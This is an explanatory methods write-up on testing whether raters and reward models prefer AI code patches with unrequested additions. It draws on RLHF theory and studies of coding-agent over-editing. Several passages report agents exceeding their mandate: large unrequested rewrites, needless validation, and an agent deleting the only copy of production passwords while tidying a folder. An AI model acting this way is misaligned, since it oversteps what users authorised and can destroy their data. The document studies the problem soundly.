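# Testing whether raters prefer AI outputs that do more than was asked

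## What the experiment measures

AI systems often do more than they were asked to do. A request for a bug fix, for example, may also produce an extra feature, a reorganised function or a new setting. An *out-of-scope addition* is anything in the output that the request neither states nor needs. Companies that build AI systems rely on raters, both human and automated, to compare outputs and pick the better one. If raters prefer outputs with additions even when a plainer output does the job equally well, systems trained on their choices will learn to add things. An experiment can test for this preference by showing raters two outputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the additions.

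### From a choice to a training signal

In a *preference judgment*, a rater sees one request and two outputs and says which output is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual rating scales. Many projects use a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better"; some early ones used eight points, which leaves no midpoint for a tie. Training pipelines mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which output the rater chose. The judgments are noisy. Lambert shows, for example, two answers that ChatGPT offered him that are so similar in content that it is hard to say what a choice between them would mean.

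Developers then train a *reward model*, a model that reads a request and an output and returns a single number. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the formula as a claim that human values really are a single number. The score represents whatever the raters happened to respond to.

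In the last step, a language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward outputs that score higher. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It can amplify raters' preferences. If additions raise the score a little and everything else is equal, the output with additions always scores higher, so maximising the score favours producing it every time, even if a sizeable minority of raters chose the other one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which gathers the published evidence, describes a similar effect with length, citing work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew toward longer answers in the preference data. RLHF could amplify a preference for additions in the same way, if raters have one.

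Human judgments are expensive, so a language model often replaces the rater. This *model judge* receives instructions, the request and both outputs, and returns a verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) calls this practice routine but the evidence on judging code mixed. Developers use the verdicts to evaluate systems and to create preference data for training, so a new model can learn a judge's preferences even if no human shares them.

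Unlike a reward model, a judge can be told what to value. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat systems. The prompt lists "depth, creativity, and level of detail" among the factors to consider, and a few lines later includes an instruction not to let length influence the decision. This complicates testing whether judges prefer additions, because a judge that picks the larger output for its depth is arguably following the prompt.

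### A bug and two patches

Here is a small Python function that should return the average of every run of `window` neighbouring numbers in a list:

```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    return [sum(values[i:i + window]) / window
            for i in range(len(values) - window)]
```

For the list 2, 4, 6, 8 and a window of two it returns 3 and 5. The last average, 7, is missing, because the loop stops one position too early (programmers call this an off-by-one error). A user reports the missing value and asks for a fix. One possible patch changes a single line:

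```python
            for i in range(len(values) - window + 1)]
```

Another makes the same correction and keeps going:

```python
def moving_average(values, window, decimals=None):
    if window < 1:
        raise ValueError("window must be at least 1")
    averages = [sum(values[i:i + window]) / window
                for i in range(len(values) - window + 1)]
    if decimals is not None:
        averages = [round(a, decimals) for a in averages]
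    return averages
```

This patch also checks its input and adds an option, `decimals`, for rounding the results. Both patches return 3, 5 and 7 and pass the tests that came with the function. The one-line patch is the *minimal version*, which does what the user requested and contains no out-of-scope additions. The longer patch is the *expanded version*, which is the minimal version plus one or more such additions. The two form a *matched pair* if someone has shown that they meet the request equally well.

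Real cases can be more extreme than this invented example. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in working Python functions and asked models to repair them. One bug was an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation, type conversion and resampling of a curve. Its patch passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Large patches are common across automated program repair. *Refine After Generation* (2026) reports that repair agents' successful patches are larger, spread over more files and structurally more complex than the reference fixes.

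### Why logs of past choices do not settle the matter

Counting how often the output with additions won in existing large collections of preference judgments would be easy, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the additions, because two naturally occurring outputs also differ in other ways.

A user might see two AI systems' answers to the request about `moving_average` and choose the one with the check and the rounding option. The log would record the same click whether the user liked the option, the other system's fix was wrong, or the chosen answer had a friendlier explanation and better variable names or just looked like more work.

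These differences do not cancel out over many entries, because they are correlated with one another, as correctness is with which model wrote the output. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) compared models on DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, and found that those that solved more tasks tended to write patches with a smaller share of necessary code (a rank correlation of −0.59). If that holds more widely, then when two models are compared, the output with additions will often come from the more capable one, and a rater who cares only about correctness will appear to prefer additions.

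Additions also make an output longer, and length and *polish* (surface qualities, such as formatting, naming, comments and tone, that don't change what the output does) have their own effects on preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), for instance, reward models and model judges favoured the more verbose response 60.1% of the time and the more structured one 89.5% of the time.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) frames the problem as one of causal inference. To learn how a feature affects people's choices, we need to see it vary while the other features stay fixed, but some combinations of features rarely occur naturally. The paper's example is that complete answers usually need elaboration, so they are rarely concise.

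They also measured how such entanglement affects a reward model's accuracy. They used the truthfulness and instruction-following scores in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. A fixed formula chose the preferred response in each pair, giving truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction following three quarters. They then trained reward models on versions of the data in which the two qualities were more or less strongly correlated. With a training correlation of 0.6, the reward model predicted 67.8% of choices on new examples of the same kind, but only 59.7% on examples where the correlation ran the other way (chance is 50%). With no correlation in training, the corresponding figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. The correlation in the original UltraFeedback data is 0.63.

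In principle, one can adjust for the other differences between outputs, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say themselves that their experiment shows a shortage of informative data rather than a logical impossibility. In practice, the adjustment covers only differences that somebody thought to measure. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) does about as well as one can with natural outputs. It scores pairs that developers had chosen between on qualities such as robustness and clarity, and estimates how strongly each quality was associated with the choice. In its opening example, the developer picked the edit with less robust code and more comments, and the model judge picked the other. We can't determine from one pair whether the comments won the developer over or the other edit's extra error handling put the developer off, and several hundred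 pairs give only correlations.

In everyday use, the person who writes the request also picks the answer, so the choice can depend on the person as well as the outputs. Someone who needs a one-line repair to a payment system probably writes different requests from someone sketching a weekend project, and probably feels differently about an unexpected option. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this confounding by user-specific objectives, and they consider a controlled experiment that randomly assigns requests and outputs to raters the gold standard.

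The experiment compares two versions of the same correct fix for the same task, written by the same author in the same style, with additions in only one. The study assigns pairs to raters at random. Length is the one other difference this design can't remove, because new functions need new lines, so the study also needs a *control version*, which is the minimal version made longer or more polished without any new function.

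Several published studies use parts of this design, but no study appears to have varied only the unrequested additions and asked both people and model judges which output they prefer overall. Zhu and colleagues, for example, showed developers pairs of working patches and asked which was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. Those answers don't measure overall preference, because a developer could choose the smaller patch on both questions and still want the larger one.

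### The preference rate and its log-odds

The main result of the experiment is a *preference rate*, the share of decided comparisons (those that aren't ties) in which the rater chose the expanded version. For example, if 220 comparisons of the two `moving_average` patches produce 20 ties, 128 choices of the expanded patch and 72 of the minimal one, the rate is 128 out of 200, or 64%. A rate of 50% means no preference either way. The number of ties should appear next to the rate, because 64% could also come from 25 decided comparisons and 195 ties, in which case raters usually favored neither version.

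For further calculation it helps to convert the rate $p$ into *log-odds*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{0.64}{0.36} \approx \log 1.78 \approx 0.58,$$

with the natural logarithm. No preference gives zero. A 64% rate for the minimal version, which is a 36% rate for the expanded one, gives −0.58, so the scale treats both directions alike.

There is a better reason for using it than symmetry. Solve the Bradley–Terry formula for the score difference and the result is exactly this quantity:

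$$r_{\text{expanded}} - r_{\text{minimal}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Under this model, raters' choices reveal the difference in how highly they value the two patches, though not the absolute value they place on either, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out. A reward model that fitted the 200 decided choices perfectly would score the expanded patch 0.58 higher. The human result therefore gives the score difference that training would act on, on the same scale as the regression model used in the analysis.

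An average preference rate doesn't show whether raters agree with each other. A rate of 64% could come from raters who each mildly prefer the expanded patch, or from a group in which 64% always choose it and 36% never do. Someone building a coding assistant would need different advice in each case.

### A preference is not yet a mistake

A rate above 50% does not alone show that raters are being misled by the amount of output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels are judgments rather than ground truth, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Lambert adds that the chosen output in a preference dataset is only the better of the alternatives shown and need not be correct.

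Users know their own situation, and some would be right to take the expanded `moving_average` patch. If customers type in the window size, the check on `window` saves somebody a confusing error message later. The maintainer of a shared library may see the same patch as a nuisance, because `decimals` needs documentation and tests, and removing it later will break any programs that have come to use it.

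Researchers need a standard besides the choice itself to call that choice an error. They can give raters one, as *PAFT* (2026) did by instructing annotators to compare two plausible patches and prefer the one that avoided unnecessary modifications. Picking the needlessly larger patch then violates the instruction, but the study no longer measures what people would prefer without it. Researchers can instead look for false beliefs behind the choice. A rater may wrongly think that the missing check caused the bug, or that sixty new lines show the author was careful. Another rater may make the same choice for a good reason, such as having careless customers. To distinguish between them, researchers need to ask follow-up questions or use raters who know the code well enough not to be misled.

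### The order of work

A study that follows this plan runs roughly as follows.

1. Write a rule for what counts as an out-of-scope addition, precise enough that two people who apply it separately to the `window` check and the `decimals` option will agree.
2. Build matched pairs for many different tasks, and verify that both versions meet the request equally well, with more than the tests that came with the code.
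3. Make control versions, for instance the one-line fix with a longer explanation and tidier comments.
4. Fix the wording of the question and decide what raters see: the changed lines, the whole file, or a description of the patch.
5. Settle the analysis and the number of pairs and raters before collecting any choices.
6. Recruit raters with different levels of expertise, and let chance decide which pairs each one sees and which version stands on the left.
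7. Give the same pairs to model judges, in both orders, and to reward models.
8. Compute the preference rates and their log-odds, and compare the expanded versions with the controls.

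## Deciding what counts as an out-of-scope addition

It is easier to check whether a request mentions something than whether fulfilling the request requires it. The user who reported the missing average in `moving_average` didn't mention a test, a changelog entry or a window size of zero, but a conscientious programmer might think a proper fix covers all three. Researchers need a rule for such cases before they build any pairs. Without one, the minimal version of one task may contain things that count as extras in the next, and the preference rate becomes an average over different comparisons.

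### Four labels

Labellers go through an output part by part and give each part one of four labels.

- *Requested*: the request names it. For `moving_average` this is the `+ 1` that brings back the last average.
- *Needed*: the request doesn't mention it, but the result would be wrong without it. Imagine a charting function elsewhere in the project that pads the short list with a blank so that the points line up. Once `moving_average` returns the right number of values, the padding shifts the whole chart, so a correct fix removes it.
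- *Implied by convention*: the project expects it with every change of this kind, for instance a regression test (one that would catch the same bug if it came back) with every bug fix.
- *Unrequested*: everything else.

An addition is out of scope if it was neither requested nor conventional for the project. If a project requires tests, for example, someone who reports a bug can expect the fix to include one, so the test counts as part of the request. Conventional parts go into both versions of a pair or into neither. The evidence for a convention has to come from the project, such as its contribution guide or recently accepted changes. Otherwise, labellers could count whatever they would have liked to see as conventional.

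The developers' own patch is not a reliable answer key, because it may include additions that the task didn't ask for. In *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that each need changes in several code repositories, one issue asked for separate default reminders for timed and all-day events in Nextcloud's calendar. The developers' patch provided them and also added three reminder presets that the issue didn't call for, so a submission could have failed the benchmark's checks for leaving the presets out. The benchmark's reviewers removed checks for unrequested functionality from 16 tasks, but only where both reviewers agreed that the required behaviour stayed intact.

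### Kinds of addition

Each unrequested part also gets a label: feature, refactor, defensive check, test or documentation. Raters may feel quite differently about each kind. A study that lumps them together could find a preference rate of 50% because raters like the tests and dislike the refactors.

Features and defensive checks are easy to confuse with fixes. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) has usable rules for telling them apart, written for sorting follow-up changes to earlier patches. A follow-up is a bug fix if the existing code crashed or gave a wrong result on some input, and a new feature if the code gains an ability it never had. A change that closes a security hole counts as a fix even if no legitimate user would notice the difference.

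By that standard, `decimals` is a feature, while the check on `window` is closer to a fix because it repairs a real defect. In the one-line version, a window of zero crashes with a division error, and for the list 2, 4, 6, 8 a window of −1 returns a list that starts with −12 without raising an error. But the user didn't report that defect, and restoring the missing average doesn't require the check. The check is therefore still an out-of-scope addition, a label that doesn't depend on whether the part is any good.

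A *refactor* restructures code without changing its external behavior. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined patches for 128 Java issues, after confirming that none was mainly a request for refactoring. A detection tool found refactorings in 37% of the human developers' patches but only 21% of the coding agents' (the models date from early 2025 or before). Many developers apparently regard some tidying as part of the job, but the agents' worst cases are hard to justify that way. One issue asked for the removal of three lines of dead code, and the agent changed 16,881 lines across 89 files. On another task, which needed only a longer timeout in an unreliable test, the maintainers had to tell the agent that "defensive coding is not required in test code".

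Labellers should record separately whether a part changes behaviour, and they should find out by running the code. A refactor by definition leaves behaviour alone, yet Tian and colleagues found that patches with refactorings were less likely to compile. It also matters who would notice a change. The window check alters what happens in calls that people may already be making, but `decimals` does nothing until somebody uses it. The expanded patch comes out like this:

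| Part | Label | Kind | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+ 1` in the range | requested | fix | returns the missing last average |
| check on `window` | unrequested | defensive check | existing calls with a window below 1 now raise a clear error |
| `decimals` parameter and rounding lines | unrequested | feature | none for existing calls; new calls can round |
| storing the list in `averages` | unrequested | refactor | none; it is there only to serve the rounding |

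If the patch also included a test for the value 7, that test would be unrequested unless the project conventionally asks for one.

### The removal test

For code, a mechanical way to get a first draft of these labels is to take a part out and see whether anything breaks. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, by Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, applies this method to 7,660 runs, from 18 models, in which a coding agent had solved its task. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, and 932 were on DeepSWE, whose tasks are longer and mostly ask for new features.

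1. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and two runs with at most one unchanged line between them count as one block. A new file is also a single block.
2. Sort the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and edits to comments or formatting.
3. Put one block back to how it was before the patch and leave the rest of the patch in place.
4. Run the task's tests. If they fail, the block is needed. If they still pass, it is unneeded.
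5. Restore the block and go on to the next one.

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of a patch's code blocks were unneeded. Of the edits agents made beyond the necessary code, 61% were tests, 21% were code and 13% were documentation. On DeepSWE, 58% of the extra edits were code. The added tests may well be worth having. When the researchers planted small artificial bugs in the patched code, the agents' added tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the tests already in the same files.

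The unneeded code usually changed the program's behaviour. For most of the unneeded blocks on SWE-bench Verified, a language model wrote extra inputs that exercised the changed code, and the researchers compared the results with and without the block. Behaviour changed for 89% of the blocks, often because the code raised or suppressed an error on an input close to the ones in the tests. When a different model wrote the inputs for a sample of 388 blocks, behaviour changed for 81% of them, compared with 89% for the same blocks with the original model's inputs. So passing the same tests is weak evidence that two versions of a patch do the same thing.

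The `moving_average` example shows where the procedure needs human help. The expanded patch changes all three lines of the original function, so it is a single block under the rule in step 1. Reverting that block brings back the original bug, so the procedure counts the whole patch, including `decimals`, as needed. More than half of the agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified also contained only one code block, which lowers the 11% average. Among patches with at least two code blocks, about a quarter of the blocks were unneeded.

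A labeller can instead split the patch by what each part does. Removing the `+ 1` makes the test that expects 3, 5 and 7 fail. Removing the window check or the two rounding lines leaves every test passing. But removing only `decimals=None` from the first line makes every call crash, because the rounding lines still refer to it, so the labeller would classify the parameter as needed. To avoid this, the labeller has to remove all the code for a feature together.

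### Why a third of the developers' code fails the test

Goel and colleagues also ran the removal test on the developers' patches for SWE-bench Verified. The test classified 33% of the code blocks in those patches as unneeded, and a stricter version classified 3% as unneeded.

The 33% and 3% figures for developers aren't directly comparable, because the 33% pools the blocks from all their patches (434 of 1,317), whereas the 3% is an average over patches, as is the 11% for agents. The developers' average under the ordinary test is 14%, so the fair comparison is 14% falling to 3%. Pooling all the blocks also gives a large drop, from 33% to about 5%.

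The ordinary test flags so much because the benchmark's tests don't cover everything a fix does. Suppose a developer corrects `moving_average` and also makes it handle missing values, which the bug report mentioned in passing. If no test contains a missing value, the tests will still pass without the lines that handle it, and those lines will be labelled "unneeded" for that reason alone.

The stricter test tries the extra inputs on three versions of the code: the full patch, the patch without the block, and the developers' patch. A block that the tests could spare still counts as needed if the developers' patch behaves like the full version and not like the version without the block. For agents this is a sensible check. It rescued 35% of the blocks that the ordinary test had flagged, and these were plausibly real parts of the fix. For 45%, the developers' patch behaved like the version without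 the block, which suggests an addition that nobody asked for. (The rest made no difference to behaviour or gave mixed results.)

However, the stricter test is circular when applied to the developers' own patches, because the reference is the patch under examination. Any block that visibly changes behaviour passes automatically, as Nextcloud's three reminder presets would. The 3% therefore doesn't show that developers hardly ever add extras, nor does the 33% show that a third of their code is excess. The choice of test also reverses the comparison with agents, whose code was on average 2.3 percentage points more necessary than the developers' under the ordinary test but 4.5 points less necessary under the stricter one.

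For labelling, the removal test works best as a filter. A person then reads the request and decides whether it needs the behaviour in each flagged block. Unflagged blocks are also worth checking, because the removal test can miss additions that share a block with the fix, and a benchmark's tests may require behaviour that wasn't requested.

### Patch size is a poor substitute

Counting lines would take much less work, but the same patches can look bloated or lean depending on which lines are counted and which measure is used. In the data of Goel and colleagues, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Leaving out test files reduces the ratio to 1.09, and counting only code blocks reduces it to 0.86.

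The reference solution used for comparison varies just as much. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared patches with the reference solutions on five benchmarks. Where Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task, its patches were larger than the reference on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. Both benchmarks consist mainly of feature requests, but FeatBench uses only changes that modify existing functions, while FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines of working code and asks the model to replace them. The opposite results therefore probably reflect differences between the reference solutions, rather than the model adding too much on one benchmark and too little on the other.

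Extra lines also have causes other than extra functions. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) had two language models label why successful patches were longer than the reference. They flagged verbose code, such as pointless intermediate variables, in around 60% of the longer patches, scope creep in 50–65%, and excessive defensive code in 20–30% (a patch could have several labels). The paper reports no human check of these labels. If they are roughly right, many of the longer patches are longer partly because they use more code to do the same thing. In the rater study, that kind of verbosity belongs in a control version.

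### When the narrow change is wrong

The smaller patch isn't necessarily the better one. Suppose `moving_average` and `moving_maximum` both get their starting positions from a helper function, `window_starts`. The last average is missing because the helper stops one position early. One programmer adds the missing position inside `moving_average`. Another corrects the helper, which also changes what `moving_maximum` returns.

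If the project's helper is documented to return every starting position, the bug is in the helper. The narrow patch then leaves `moving_maximum` wrong and adds a special case that will cause an error later, perhaps by making `moving_average` return one value too many once someone fixes the helper. But if `moving_maximum` leaves out the last position on purpose, changing the helper breaks working code. Sometimes neither the request nor the project shows which behavior is intended, and the best response may be to ask the user. More tests can't resolve this, because whoever writes them must first decide what `moving_maximum` should return.

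Cutting a patch down mechanically carries a similar risk. Goel and colleagues removed every code block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests, always leaving at least one block. Of the 2,495 patches they cut down, 11% no longer solved the task. More than half of the removed blocks were needed according to the stricter test.

The minimal version in a matched pair is therefore the smallest output that fully meets the request, even if a smaller output would meet part of it. If a study paired the narrow `moving_average` patch with the corrected helper in a project where the helper is at fault, raters who chose the larger patch would be choosing the correct one. Tasks where the evidence doesn't settle what the request covers have no agreed minimal version and shouldn't be used for pairs in the main comparison.

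Errors also happen in the other direction, when an addition damages the fix. *Adversarial Review* (2026), which has several model roles criticise a patch before submission, describes a request to add one argument to a table writer in the astronomy library astropy. A 24-line patch passed the hidden tests. The review process produced a 32-line patch that failed. It added a new `read()` method and removed an existing class variable, following a comment from the reviewing model about what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. According to the paper, neither extra was necessary. Whether or not that is right, the two patches aren't a matched pair, because only one of them works.

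### Writing the scope into the request

Stating the boundary in the request, as in "fix the missing average and change nothing else", would avoid disputes, but a benchmark of coding agents suggests that it also changes the behaviour under study. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers unauthorised actions, such as deleting files, rather than extra content in a patch. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. An agent that deletes the passwords is overeager even though it also cleared the rubbish.

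Qu and colleagues ran 76 such scenarios in two forms that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. The agent Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. For two other models, removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% and from 3.9% to 21.1%. The researchers concluded that an agent that reads the boundary in the prompt matches its actions to that text instead of working out the boundary for itself.

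The size of the effect is less certain than those figures make it look. The 76 scenarios were a hand-picked pilot. In the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the number of files and other features, the difference between no stated boundary and an explicit one shrank to about 3 points for the two models with published breakdowns. A difference that small could easily be chance.

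Raters could respond in the same way, because "change nothing else" would affect them much as *PAFT* affected its annotators by telling them to avoid unnecessary modifications. The detailed scope rule therefore belongs in the labellers' manual, while the requests keep the loose wording of real users. This makes the choice of tasks more important, because labellers have to be able to tell what is in scope from that wording and the project.

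### A labelling procedure

*A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) is the best model for organising the work. To find out which lines of a bug fix fixed the bug, the researchers had four people independently label every changed line in 3,498 sets of changes from 28 Java projects. The labels included bug fix, refactoring, test, documentation, whitespace and unrelated improvement. A line received a label if at least three of the four people agreed.

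Even so, 14.3% of the lines in production code had no agreed label, mostly because people disagreed about whether a change was part of the fix or unrelated to it. This experiment requires the same judgment, so a similar share of disputes is likely, or a larger one if the tasks are feature requests, where the boundary is vaguer than for bugs.

For this experiment, each labeller gets the request, the project's conventions and the whole patch with one part highlighted. They choose one of the four labels or "unsure", and write a sentence explaining why. They work alone, without knowing which model or person wrote the patch, what the removal test found, or which version raters preferred. A labeller who knew that raters liked the `decimals` option would find it easier to believe that the project's conventions called for it. The simplest way to prevent this is to finish the labels before any rater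 sees a pair.

Qu and colleagues did not take such precautions. Two annotators re-examined 50 runs, but they could see the verdicts of the benchmark's automatic rule. The rule had already flagged every run that they marked as overeager. It may have missed no overeager runs, or the annotators may have been influenced by its verdicts, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

Agreement between labellers needs a correction for luck, since two people who mark nearly everything "needed" will agree most of the time without thinking. *Cohen's kappa* makes this correction for a pair of labellers. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ the share expected from chance, then

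$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The two annotators agreed on 88% of the 50 runs. One flagged 15 runs and the other flagged 19, so by chance both would flag a run 0.30 × 0.38 = 11.4% of the time and both would pass it 0.70 × 0.62 = 43.4% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is therefore 0.548. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548), or about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A study should report kappa separately for each kind of addition, because good agreement on tests and documentation could hide poor agreement on defensive checks.

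Language models can help identify out-of-scope additions, but they shouldn't make the final decision. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every piece of a finished patch, usually one the model had written, and drop what they couldn't justify. About two thirds of the dropped code was unneeded by the stricter test, but the models found only 36% of the unneeded code. The researchers have also drafted, but not yet carried out, a protocol for people to label 80 blocks. The annotators wouldn't see the test result or the model's name, but they would see labels suggested by two language models, and the researchers acknowledge that people may anchor on these. Showing the suggestions only after an annotator has committed to a label would avoid that.

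Disputed parts stay in the data as a separate class, because discarding them would leave a sample of easy cases. Herbold and colleagues criticise earlier work for this, including a study in which Herzig and Zeller couldn't classify 2,498 of 3,047 bug-fixing commits. Forcing labellers to agree creates a different problem, because a part that half of them consider necessary would enter the experiment as a plain extra. Raters can still judge pairs that differ in a disputed part, as long as the results appear separately from the main preference rate. If raters choose the larger version much more often in those pairs, they may simply agree with the labellers who thought the part belonged in the fix.

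## Building pairs that are equally correct

Labelling separates the fix from the extras within one patch, but the experiment needs two patches with the same fix and different extras. Researchers can get them in four ways: add something to a minimal version, cut the extras out of a large patch, pick two existing outputs that both pass the tests, or have a model write both from prompts that differ in one clause. Adding to a minimal version gives the most control, so the main set of pairs should be built this way. The other three methods produce extras that look more like what AI systems really write, but they also introduce more unplanned differences between the two patches.

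### Adding an extra to a minimal version

This method requires a fix that everyone accepts as minimal, which real bug reports rarely include. Zhu and colleagues therefore planted the bugs themselves. They took 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with reference solutions and tests, and added one or two small faults to each solution, such as changing `<` to `<=` or shifting a list index by one. They kept a task only if the altered function failed its tests. The minimal fix is to reverse the planted faults. In half of the tasks this means changing a single token (one word, number or symbol of the code), and no fix touches more than two lines.

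Reversing a planted bug isn't always the smallest fix. On a similar set of planted bugs, 8.5% of the correct repairs by models the team had trained changed fewer tokens than the reversal. This does no harm here, because the reversal restores the original function and adds nothing to it. A bigger limitation is that the functions average about ten lines. In a large project, people could more easily disagree about where the fix belongs.

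A programmer or a language model then adds one extra to the fixed function, changing existing lines only where the extra requires it. The rounding option, for example, changes `return` to `averages =`. For `moving_average`, this could give one version with only the window check, another with only `decimals`, and a third with both, so the study can estimate the effect of each. Comparing the files line by line shows whether anything else changed.

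If a writer makes the second version by adding extras to the first, both have the same fix, names and formatting. But if the writer adds only sensible checks, the preference rate applies only to sensible checks, and AI systems may add worse ones. It therefore helps to copy the kinds of extras that models add unprompted. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs that changed far more than necessary (a repair could get several labels). Of these, 64% added broad validation or fallbacks, 63% rewrote the computation instead of patching it, and 24% added features such as richer plots. Adding extras to a shared fix can reproduce the validation and the features, but not the rewrites, because a rewrite replaces the code that the two versions should share.

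The added code may also look as if someone else wrote it. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* when they built pairs that differ in style. For 1,471 of their 2,944 pairs, they took a Python snippet with few comments or no functions and had a small model, CodeGemma-7B, rewrite it with many comments or several functions. They read the rewritten snippets to check that the style hadn't drifted, and ran both versions. The outputs differed for about 14% of the snippets. The researchers traced these differences to randomly generated test values and minor formatting, so they kept all the pairs. Reading takes the most time in this method, since a model can write an extra in seconds but a person has to go through every pair.

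### Cutting the extras out of a large patch

One way to build a pair is to start with a patch that a coding agent wrote and have a person cut the parts that seem unneeded based on the removal test. The additions are then ones the agent actually made, and the same author wrote both versions.

Cutting leaves traces, though. Without the check and the rounding, the expanded `moving_average` patch becomes:

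```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    averages = [sum(values[i:i + window]) / window
                for i in range(len(values) - window + 1)]
    return averages
```

The variable `averages` now serves no purpose, and a rater might mark the minimal version down for it. Removing the variable fixes that, but then a person has partly rewritten the minimal version but not the other.

Extras are also easy to miss. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* pruned patches automatically and removed only 67% of the unneeded code, so a third of it would have stayed in the supposedly minimal versions.

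Goel and colleagues also traced each unneeded block to the step at which the agent wrote it. Only 4% of the unneeded code came from debugging steps, while 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing the fix itself. The extras are therefore rarely debugging leftovers that are easy to delete afterwards. Separating them from the fix takes a person who understands it, which makes this the most laborious method per pair. The patches whose extras can be separated cleanly probably contain more standalone options and fewer refactors than agents' patches in general.

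I would use it for a smaller second set of pairs.

 If raters treat these authentic additions much as they treat the commissioned ones, the main result is easier to trust.

### Picking two outputs that both pass

Finished outputs are easy to collect, but two that pass the same tests may differ in every other way. For *CodeAlignBench*, Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) had seven models solve programming puzzles from competition websites and drew two solutions per puzzle that passed every test. They balanced the draw across models, because stronger models pass more often and would otherwise have supplied most of the code. Thirty developers picked the solution they preferred and wrote instructions for improving the other one. Of the 228 instructions in the final catalogue, 54 are about speed or memory, 29 about using a different algorithm and 6 about correctness, including unhandled edge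 cases. A developer who picks a solution containing an extra could be choosing it for any of these reasons rather than for the extra.

Public voting sites control for even fewer differences between answers. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where users send a request to two anonymous models, run the code from both and vote. One program may work and the other fail, and users can vote "both bad". The two answers can even be in different programming languages, so the researchers recalculated their ranking of models using only pairs in the same language. The site's practice of showing the two outputs together, once both programs have run, is worth copying because it keeps a faster model from gaining an advantage.

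Occasionally two natural outputs form a nearly perfect pair. *PAFT* gives an example from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. A loop stops too early because the code uses `break` instead of `continue`. A model trained to preserve existing code changes only that word. The same base model with ordinary training also fixes the bug and passes the tests, but adds a check for missing or empty text that the fix doesn't need. Researchers could search large collections of outputs for such pairs, though most would probably involve small additions.

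### Two prompts that differ in one clause

Zhu and colleagues gave 50 model configurations the same repair tasks under two prompts. One ended "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible." The same method could produce pairs in bulk, using the first prompt for the expanded version and the second for the minimal one.

To see how well the clause works, it helps to know how the researchers measured excess editing. They counted the fewest tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one function into another, and divided by the token count of the longer function. Call this distance $d$. If $C$ is the broken code, $G$ the known fix and $M$ the model's repair, the excess is

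$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C).$$

The body of the broken `moving_average` has 28 tokens. The one-line fix adds two, for a distance of 2/30, or about 0.07. The expanded patch has 63 tokens and is 36 edits from the broken body, for a distance of 36/63, or about 0.57. Its excess is the difference, about 0.50, which puts it just inside the group of 530 large repairs that GPT-5.5 labelled.

With the preservation clause, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 configurations. Added *cognitive complexity*, a score that rises with branches and nesting, fell by 26.6%. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1). Because the clause changes correctness as well as size, a study that uses it to build pairs has to drop every task on which either version fails, and those are likely to be the harder tasks.

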